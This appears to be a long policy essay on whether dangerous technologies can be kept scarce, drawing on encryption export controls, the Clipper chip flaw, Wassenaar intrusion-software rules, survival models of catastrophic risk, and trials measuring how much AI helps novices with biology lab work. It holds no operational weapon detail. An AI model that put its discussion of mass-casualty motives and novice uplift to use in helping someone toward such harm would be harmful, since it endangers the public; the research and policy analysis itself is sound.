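In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that nuclear nonproliferation has taken an enormous toll, including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Encryption has no comparable physical bottleneck.

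### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary computers to search in the 1990s. A 128-bit key has too many for any computer to search.

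During the Cold War, strong encryption was used mainly by armies, diplomats and spies, and the United States classed it as a munition. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it, as they would for a missile. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licences and had an obvious interest in weak encryption abroad. The rule affected few people until companies began connecting their computers to public networks.

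In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which let anyone with a home computer encrypt email strongly. He gave it away, other people put it on the internet, and copies were soon in use abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code, its human-readable instructions, as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. For a later version, volunteers in Europe legally imported the printed pages, scanned them and rebuilt the program.

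Commercial software was easier to control, because companies had offices and revenues to lose. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market programs with keys of 40 bits or less. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the weaker version, using spare computer time at research institutes.

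The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping a way in. The Clipper chip, which it announced in 1993, was for use in telephones:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
2. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh key and used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The chip also sent a short data field containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key.
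4. Police with legal authority could collect both halves of the permanent key, unlock the call's key and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in step 3. The receiving chip checked that the data field was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random fields until one passed, usually in under an hour, and make a strongly encrypted call that police could not unlock.

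The flaw in Clipper mattered less than its lack of customers. Using the chip was voluntary, so criminals could buy something else, and foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. The government bought several thousand of the telephones, but hardly anyone else did.

### The courts and the retreat

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement amounted to censorship in advance. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeal panel upheld Bernstein's position two to one in 1999.

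The appeal court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules first. The case added to the pressure for change but left no binding appeal ruling.

By then the government had been loosening its export controls for several years. In 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, and let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop ways for police to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. From January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Some reporting requirements and embargoes remain.

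### Why the control failed

A program is information, so its owner can give it to someone else at no cost and still have it. When Libya bought centrifuges, only Libya had them, and a ship carrying them could be searched. Once the encryption program PGP was on the internet, every user could supply any number of others. The US government failed to stop the first copy from leaving the country, and it would have had to stop every copy to keep the program from spreading abroad.

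Mathematicians outside the United States could also design strong encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. A customer in Germany who could not buy a strong American product could buy a Swiss or Israeli one, so the US export rule cost American companies sales without keeping encryption scarce. In 2000 the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as its new national standard.

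The control on encryption probably ended mainly because defenders needed the technology. In 1991 few people had an urgent reason to encrypt anything, but by 1999 banks and shops were taking payments over the internet. Weak keys made it easier for spies to read a foreign official's email, but also for thieves to steal card numbers. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, credit encryption with making online banking and commerce possible.

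The control still had some effect while it lasted. For most of the 1990s, ordinary software sold outside North America had weak encryption or none, and most people used whatever their software came with. Criminals and foreign officials who knew about PGP could use it, but many didn't bother. Intelligence agencies probably read a good deal of traffic that stronger encryption would have hidden. Outsiders cannot judge how useful this was, because the agencies keep the results secret.

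Some of the harm outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that an attacker could make many browsers and websites use the short keys that the export rules had required. Programmers had left support for these keys in the software, and breaking one cost about $100 in rented computer time.

### A rule about attack tools

A control on encryption hurt defenders, which may seem unsurprising because encryption protects its user. A later rule had much the same problem, even though it was aimed at tools for breaking into computers.

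The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of exporting countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control their export under their own laws. It replaced CoCom, which kept a similar list of goods that Western countries would not sell to the Soviet bloc. President Kennedy complained at a 1963 news conference that there was always pressure to dilute the CoCom list.

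In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software". European companies, including Italy's Hacking Team, had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. The new entry described intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that also takes data, changes data, or makes a program run someone else's instructions.

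The drafters knew that researchers handle such software every day, so they controlled the products that create, deliver or operate it and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the software itself. But researchers who find a flaw often write a small program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real, and send it to the manufacturer with an explanation. The manufacturer is often in another country, so the explanation could count as an export of controlled knowledge.

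When the US Commerce Department published a draft of its version in May 2015, many security companies and researchers objected. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew that autumn from a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws in mobile phones so that the makers can fix them.

The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and the American delegation went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software controls to focus on tools that command and control intrusion software. The United States brought a version of the controls into force in 2022.

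The exemptions brought back the need to judge a sender's purpose, which denial is supposed to avoid. A customs officer can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample without knowing why anyone wants it, but the same piece of code may be a warning to a manufacturer or part of an attack. The controls have been more useful against a few known sellers. In 2016, for example, Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to apply for each sale outside Europe.

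### The conditions for denial

These cases suggest four conditions for denial to work:

| Condition | Fissile material | Strong encryption | Intrusion tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders can't copy it | Yes | No | No |
| Nearly all suppliers cooperate | Mostly, although Khan found others | No, many foreign companies sold it | No, and skilled people can write their own |
| Few people have a harmless need for it | Yes, mainly some reactors and laboratories | No, eventually everyone online | No, security staff use them daily |
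| Inspectors can notice a loss in time to act | Often, if the government lets them in | No | Rarely |

The ability to copy matters most, because it determines whether denial can continue after a single failure. North Korea's acquisition of nuclear weapons was a bad failure, but it did not give the weapons to anyone else, and governments could still deny fissile material to other countries. Denial has to succeed every time with something people can copy, such as the encryption program PGP, which governments could no longer withhold once it had leaked.

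The third condition is hard to meet for household chemicals that can also be used to make explosives. The fourth is easy to forget because the IAEA has made it look routine. Inspectors can tell when uranium is missing because someone weighed it beforehand, and they have time to act because turning it into a weapon takes days at least.

Fissile material comes close to meeting all four conditions, yet keeping it scarce has required a treaty, a permanent inspectorate and, in Iran's case, air strikes. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint, and they cite this as one reason not to apply it to AI. A cheaper, easily hidden way of enriching uranium would weaken most of the system at once.

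### Does encryption prove much?

The failure of US controls on encryption is weak evidence about what a determined effort could do. Encryption could hide a murderer's messages, but it was never a weapon of mass harm, and the government's attempt to control it was half-hearted. Officials left domestic use legal, prosecuted almost nobody and gave way when businesses complained. If PGP could have destroyed a city, they would have searched homes, shut down networks and threatened any country that refused to do the same, and most of the public would have supported them.

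The objection is right about how hard the government tried. Secrecy can also be worthwhile when few people need the information. The US Department of Energy still blacks out most of the Nth Country reports, nearly sixty years later. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of such documents, finds it hard to object to the principle. Keeping the details secret makes a weapons programme a little slower and harder, with almost no harm to anyone else.

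Dangerous information is as easy to copy as any other. A government that took the danger more seriously might prevent or delay the first leak by starting earlier and punishing more harshly. After a leak, it would still have to find every copy, including those in countries that refused to help. Bostrom's imagined government faces the highest possible stakes, and it loses many cities even in the optimistic version, with police raids, constant surveillance and executions on the spot.

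The encryption dispute is therefore a poor guide to how hard a government would try to control a deadlier technology. It is more useful for judging what that effort could achieve once copies were in circulation. Unusually, the dispute also ended well, because the technology that spread beyond government control mostly protected people.

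## What changes when the number of holders grows

A government that has failed to keep a technology scarce needs to know how much danger each additional holder adds. The simplest estimate is a multiplication:

expected attacks per year = number of holders × chance that each holder attacks in a year

Suppose each holder has the same one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, however many holders there are. Nine holders would then produce about one attack every 111,000 years, while a billion would produce about a thousand a year.

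When a single attack could be catastrophic, unlike a burglary, the average matters less than the chance of getting through with none at all.

### The survival model

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, worked out that chance in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). His model has two quantities:

- E is the number of people or groups who are able to cause the collapse of civilisation, each deciding independently.
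- P is the chance that any one of them causes it in a given year.

"Collapse" here means a loss of technology so severe that, for example, people could no longer send signals to other stars. The formula takes three steps:

1. The chance that one holder gets through a year without causing a collapse is 1 − P.
2. If the holders decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is (1 − P)^E.
3. If nothing changes from year to year, the chance that civilisation lasts y years is C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

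The median time to collapse is the value of y at which C(y) falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). For small P, ln(1 − P) is approximately −P, so the median is about 0.7/(E × P). Doubling either the number of holders, E, or the chance that each one acts, P, therefore roughly halves the median time.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, tried several ways of estimating E. With P at one in a million a year, they give very different results:

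| Who could cause a collapse | E | Median time to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| People able to start a nuclear war | 2 | 347,000 years |
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | 29,000 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 250 years |
| Experienced authors on genetic techniques | 180,000 | 3.9 years |

The last figure comes from PubMed, an index of medical research. About 180,000 people wrote five or more articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. Sotos used them as a stand-in for people who might know how to make a plague that ended civilisation. He also counted the very rich, in case such a project needed money more than knowledge. Both counts are crude. For example, someone who has written five papers knows the methods but may not be able to design such a plague.

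The model began as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Half of the remaining civilisations would collapse in each median time, leaving only about one in 10^24 after 80 such periods. Cooper (2013), a mathematician, had already proposed a similar answer in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. Cooper argued that any species advanced enough to build rockets would almost immediately learn to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and would destroy itself when some individual designed a pathogen to kill everyone. The lack of any sign of other civilisations only weakly supports either argument, because it has many other possible explanations, such as life being very rare.

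Sotos also used the formula to calculate the effect of one more holder. Adding one to 3,000 shortens the median by 28 days, but adding one to 30,000 shortens it by less than seven hours. He concluded that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, might add little to the danger people already pose. That conclusion depends heavily on the numbers used. By his own method, a machine with a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year is equivalent to 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance. Adding it to a world with 3,000 capable people would cut the median from 231 years to about 13.

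Sotos was more worried about narrower software that gives non-experts a specialist's knowledge, because it would raise E. At any realistic scale, taking the technology away from one person barely changes the median, while a tool that makes thousands more people capable can change it a great deal.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. His imagined world, in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, is the "easy nukes" thought experiment. He sets it in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which is roughly how the world is now. It has three features:

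- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when countries' vital security interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual". The argument then runs as follows:

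1. A discovery lets an ordinary person destroy a city using materials that are already everywhere.
2. The knowledge spreads, because someone leaks it or other scientists rediscover it.
3. Human character varies so much that some small fraction of people would use it, whether from hatred, delusion, a plan for extortion or curiosity.
4. The threat of punishment does not deter all of them, and the police can't find them all beforehand.
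5. A small fraction of billions of people is still a large number, and they can act separately without any common plan.
6. Together they destroy enough cities to devastate civilisation.

Bostrom calls a technology for which this argument holds a "Type-1 vulnerability". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

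Some of the premises are better supported than others. The first is false for nuclear weapons, and no one knows whether it will become true of some other technology. The second fits the history of encryption well. The third is plausible for a population of billions, but estimating the size of the fraction requires evidence about motives. The fourth holds in every existing country, but Bostrom would make it false through surveillance close enough to catch anyone preparing an attack.

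Premises 1 and 6 can also trade off against each other, so the more damage one attack can do, the harder it can be to carry out and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a disease that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

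Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He argues that halving their number would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for devastation might be several hundred or just one. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

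In the survival model, by contrast, halving P doubles the median survival time. But with 180,000 holders, the median only rises from 3.9 years to 7.7, and the chance of lasting a century is still about one in 8,000.

### Holders who influence one another

Step 2 of the survival formula assumes that holders decide independently. If 1,000 of them belong to one organisation and act only on its leader's orders, they count as one holder. A war or a new ideology can make many holders dangerous at once, so attacks cluster in certain years. For the same average number of attacks, clustering leaves more years with none, so the independent model is somewhat too pessimistic.

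Bostrom points out that after one nuclear attack of this kind, the idea would be familiar everywhere and more people would be likely to try it. Such imitation matters a great deal for easy nukes, where devastation takes hundreds of attacks, but not in the survival model, where the first attack ends civilisation.

### Unequal and unknown chances

The 180,000 scientists do not all have the same P, but Sotos shows that this hardly matters as long as no one's P is above about 10 per cent, because the median then depends almost entirely on the sum of everyone's P. Someone six times as dangerous as the others counts as six people. A single extreme case can still dominate the sum. If one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, the median would fall from about 250 years to 4.2.

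The extreme billionaire raises the average chance as well as the spread. If the average stays the same, unequal chances lower survival slightly. Two holders with a 10 per cent chance each will both hold back in 81 per cent of years. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, the figure is 80 per cent. Even if all the risk from the 180,000 scientists came from one of them, the chance of surviving a year would fall only from 83.5 to 82 per cent.

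Uncertainty about a P that everyone shares has a much larger effect, in the opposite direction. With 180,000 holders and P known to be one in a million, the chance of surviving ten years is 17 per cent. If P is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, its average is the same, but the chance of survival is 84 per cent at the low value and 3 per cent at the high one, which averages 43 per cent. The average is higher because the chance of survival can fall by at most 17 points, to zero, but can rise by much more.

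A harder problem is that P may not be a yearly chance. Bostrom's one in a million is a share of people, whereas P in the survival model is a new risk from each person every year. If willingness to destroy civilisation were a fixed trait of one person in a million, there would be an 84 per cent chance that none of the 180,000 had it, in which case the danger would come only from newcomers. If 6,000 people joined the field each year as others retired, the median time before a willing one arrived would be about 115 years instead of 3.9. People do change, through illness or a grievance, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

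### Attempts that fail

In the survival model, P is the chance that a holder ends civilisation, which is the chance that the holder tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying, and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the median survival time would be about 3,900 years.

The chance of success also varies with an attacker's resources. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assumed many weak actors and a few powerful ones, and found that a powerful actor was the most likely culprit unless the chain was short.

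In a simplified example, a professional succeeds at each step of a task 90 per cent of the time and an amateur 50 per cent. Over ten steps, the professional has a 35 per cent chance of finishing and the amateur about 0.1 per cent, so even 100 amateurs together are less likely to produce a success than one professional. With only three steps, the chances are 73 and 12.5 per cent, and the 100 amateurs are by far the greater danger. A technology that removes steps can therefore shift most of the risk from a few powerful organisations to a large number of individuals.

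Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that finding out how a new organism spreads will remain very hard. Spread depends mostly on the environment, so the organism's makers can't calculate it from the design and would need slow, expensive tests. Montague concludes that only well-resourced groups that mean to do harm could cause a global catastrophe. If so, counting skilled scientists greatly overstates E. Montague offers this as a theoretical model because data are lacking. Montague also predicts that neither better biotechnology nor AI will make the tests much easier, which is a bold prediction given how fast both are changing.

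### Risks that rise and fall

Step 3 of the survival formula assumes that P and E, the number of holders, stay constant, but mass access usually means that E is growing. With a constant 3,000 holders, the median survival time is 231 years. If the number starts at 3,000 and grows by 20 per cent a year, the median falls to about 21 years.

Society can reduce the risk by learning from attacks. A failed or small attack can lead to new laws, better guards or tighter control of materials, as the attacks of 2001 did at American nuclear plants. Collapse is eventually certain if the annual risk stays fixed, but civilisation may never collapse if the risk falls fast enough that its total over all future years is finite. If 180,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing collapse in a year, the expected number of collapses is 0.18 a year. If that rate fell by 30 per cent every year, the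 chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 55 per cent. But society can learn only from attacks it survives and near misses it notices.

Defences reduce E directly, because people whose attacks would no longer cause a collapse are no longer counted. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a society with flame-resistant materials, fire brigades and building laws. Sotos doubts that defences against engineered disease will keep up, because a microbe can spread before anyone has a treatment, and a treatment, unlike a weapon, has to be safe.

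A collapse might also be temporary. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated several possible futures over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. Civilisation collapsed about 4.5 times on average in the "Sword of Damocles" scenario and never in "Golden Age". These results depend on each scenario's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how likely a recovery would be, but they show that "median time to collapse" need not mean the time until civilisation ends for good.

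### The missing value of P

The survival model reliably describes how risk scales. If E rises a thousandfold and nothing else changes, the median survival time falls to a thousandth, whatever the value of P. But predicting when anything will happen requires a value for P, which the model doesn't provide. Nobody has measured P. One in a million is a round number, and Sotos thinks it is probably too low.

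History sets only a loose upper limit on P, the chance that a given holder ends civilisation in a given year. Suppose 180,000 people have been able to do so since the end of 2015. If P were one in a million, the chance of surviving the eleven years since then would have been about 14 per cent. If P were above roughly 1.5 in a million, it would have been less than 5 per cent. Our survival is therefore mild evidence against there being 180,000 holders with a P of one in a million. But it can't be used to distinguish a P of one in ten million from one in a billion, although the median time to catastrophe is 39 years for the first and 3,900 years for the second. Survival may be even weaker evidence than this, because anyone doing the calculation is necessarily in a world that survived.

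### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Bostrom's broader claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

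Nielsen proposes a rough converse, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It states that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. The converse is only rough because a technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity, but no more, would make the world vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and could leave it friendly by Nielsen's. Nielsen regards the two hypotheses as positions on a continuum.

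There is a reasonable case that the world is friendly. No civilisation is known to have destroyed itself with its own invention, and the most powerful weapon so far turned out to need a very scarce material. Protective technology has improved along with dangerous technology. Someone who thinks the world is friendly can support open scientific research, and support bans on particular products, such as leaded petrol, once they prove harmful.

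Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium, each grain protected by a thin coating. The inhabitants would never have seen fire and would have every reason to think their world was safe. Once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could use a spark and a little oxygen to start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example shows how a long safe history can be misleading. Accidents produce very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the science can deliberately create a dangerous one.

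Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology that might ever exist. Nielsen thinks people can still judge how plausible each is. He sees fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics as reasons for caution because they would have been so hard to predict. He is no longer sure that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue for ever, but he does not yet know what should replace it.

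## Do the people who want mass harm lack only the skill?

In the survival model, a tool that makes more people capable of causing a catastrophe increases the danger, but the size of the increase depends on who those people are. Ten thousand more virologists with careers and families would probably add less danger than a hundred people who already want to kill strangers and who have just learned how to do it.

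In 2000 Joy warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, took up the warning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. The argument has five premises:

1. To cause mass deaths deliberately, a person needs both the motive and the ability.
2. The ability has been rare, because it took scarce materials, large facilities or years of training.
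3. People with the ability seldom have the motive. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose.
4. AI could give the ability to people who have the motive but not the skill, by guiding them through each step and helping when something goes wrong.
5. Among millions of users over several years, at least one such person will act.

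Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people wants to kill on a huge scale, and one in 10,000 knows how. If skill and motive are unrelated, an average of 0.8 people have both. If skilled people are only a tenth as likely as everyone else to have the motive, the average falls to 0.08. Now suppose a tool gives the skill to a tenth of the population, regardless of temperament. About 800 people then have both. Most of the increase in this example comes from the number of people who gain the skill, and less from breaking the link between ability and a peaceful disposition, which is the effect of AI that Amodei stresses.

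Hardly anyone disputes that a deliberate attack takes both motive and ability. People disagree about whether lack of skill stops those who have the motive, and about how much of that skill AI can supply.

### Three past attackers

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 people and injuring hundreds. It had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons, despite having thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. Aum wanted mass deaths and lacked the skill to cause them, so it fits the argument. But its scientists count against the claim that people with the ability seldom have the motive, because they were the kind of educated people who are supposed to have too much to lose.

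Bruce Ivins studied anthrax vaccines for the US Army. The FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If Ivins was guilty, he had rare skill and didn't use it to kill as many people as possible. The letters warned whoever opened them, and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

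Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and wounded many others with home-made bombs over 17 years. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. That may be true, but Kaczynski sent most of his bombs to people he had chosen, and it isn't clear that he would have wanted a weapon that killed at random. However, he did put a bomb on an airliner in 1979, which failed to explode properly.

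Amodei writes that these attackers lacked the ability to make a contagious disease, and that this is why none of them used one. That is very plausible for Aum and Kaczynski, but less certain for Ivins, an experienced microbiologist who may never have wanted to use one. Of these attackers, only Aum clearly combined a wish for mass deaths with a lack of skill. Al-Qaeda is a second example, since it worked on anthrax in Afghanistan before 2001 without producing a weapon. Two cases are enough to show that such attackers exist, but both were organisations, so we can infer little from them about how many lone individuals would do the same.

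Education doesn't guarantee a peaceful disposition either. The sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily over-represented among violent Islamist radicals. That finding may not apply to virologists, and Amodei says only that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated".

### Why most attackers choose simple weapons

Most of the attacks since 1970 in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database involved bombs or guns. Well under 1 per cent involved chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

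One explanation is that most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as they can. In the 1970s Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation argued that they wanted a large audience more than a large number of deaths, because a massacre could turn their supporters against them. His argument fits groups with a political programme better than it fits Aum or al-Qaeda.

Another explanation is practical. Adam Dolnik, who studied how terrorist groups innovate, found that most prefer to copy or slightly improve methods that have already worked. A gun is familiar and usually works the first time. An exotic weapon needs months of preparation and testing, during which the police may find the group or the weapon may kill its makers.

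If attackers don't want mass deaths, AI that makes them easier to cause will change little. If they do want them but find the work too slow and unreliable, AI could remove the obstacle. Attackers' past behaviour is mostly consistent with either explanation. Aum's use of sarin after its biological work had failed suggests that it would have used something worse if it could have. On the other hand, in 2016 a man in Nice killed 86 people with a rented lorry, an attack that required no skill beyond driving. Millions of people could do the same but hardly any do, which suggests that few want to.

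### Tacit knowledge

A recipe may tell a baker to knead the dough until it feels right, but a beginner doesn't know what "right" feels like. Scholars call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge. It is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. If laboratory biology depends heavily on it, a chatbot that can recite every textbook may still be little help to a novice.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even governments with large budgets and many scientists struggled to produce biological weapons, partly because the know-how belonged to teams and did not transfer easily to other people or places.

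Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological catastrophes. They distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as a steady hand.
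- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learned to work together.

An AI model can plausibly supply some of the judgement that isn't written down, and perhaps do the work of a few missing colleagues, but a novice still has to practise to develop the manual skill.

Jia and colleagues argue that the practice need not take long. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they think a dangerous result may not require that skill. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they point to the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year.

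These figures weaken the premise that the ability is rare, at least for basic skills. They are less informative about someone working alone in secret, because nearly all those students had teachers to correct their mistakes and several years at university to learn.

### Trials with novices

Novice uplift is how much a tool raises an unskilled person's chance of completing a task that normally needs an expert. The natural way to measure it is to give novices a task, let half of them use AI, and divide the AI group's success rate by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference.

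*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had internet access, and the other five had both internet access and ChatGPT o1, a model that OpenAI released in late 2024. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With so few people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. An earlier version of ChatGPT had repeatedly told the volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

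Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

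The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, but nobody gave them a procedure or showed them how to use the equipment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

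In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices only at a computer. They gave eight sets of biology problems to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and to 47 people who could program and had scientific or technical training. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems.

| Study | AI models | Novices | Task | Success with AI divided by success without it |
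|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1, from late 2024 | 10 | One laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3, from too few people to mean much |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 57 | Problems on a computer | 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

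In the large laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The interval around the ratio of these two rates is so wide that the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6.

The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

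AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That suggests a modest benefit, though they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

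The high success rate at growing cells is also relevant to the dispute over tacit knowledge. The work requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult without a teacher. More than half of those using only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video demonstrates technique better than text does.

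The computer study had a much clearer result. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. *Novice Uplift?*, a sceptical commentary, puts the novices' accuracy at roughly 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so they still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than with a novice directing them. This suggests that the novices did poorly partly because they couldn't recognise a good answer when they had one, a problem that would shrink with a model that can do more of the work on its own.

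### Bad hands or bad advice?

Many readers took the laboratory trial as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after going back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

The DNA task begins with choosing materials, which people can do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded in the laboratory. However, many of the 56 had asked for several materials and used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were following a plan that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41 per cent.

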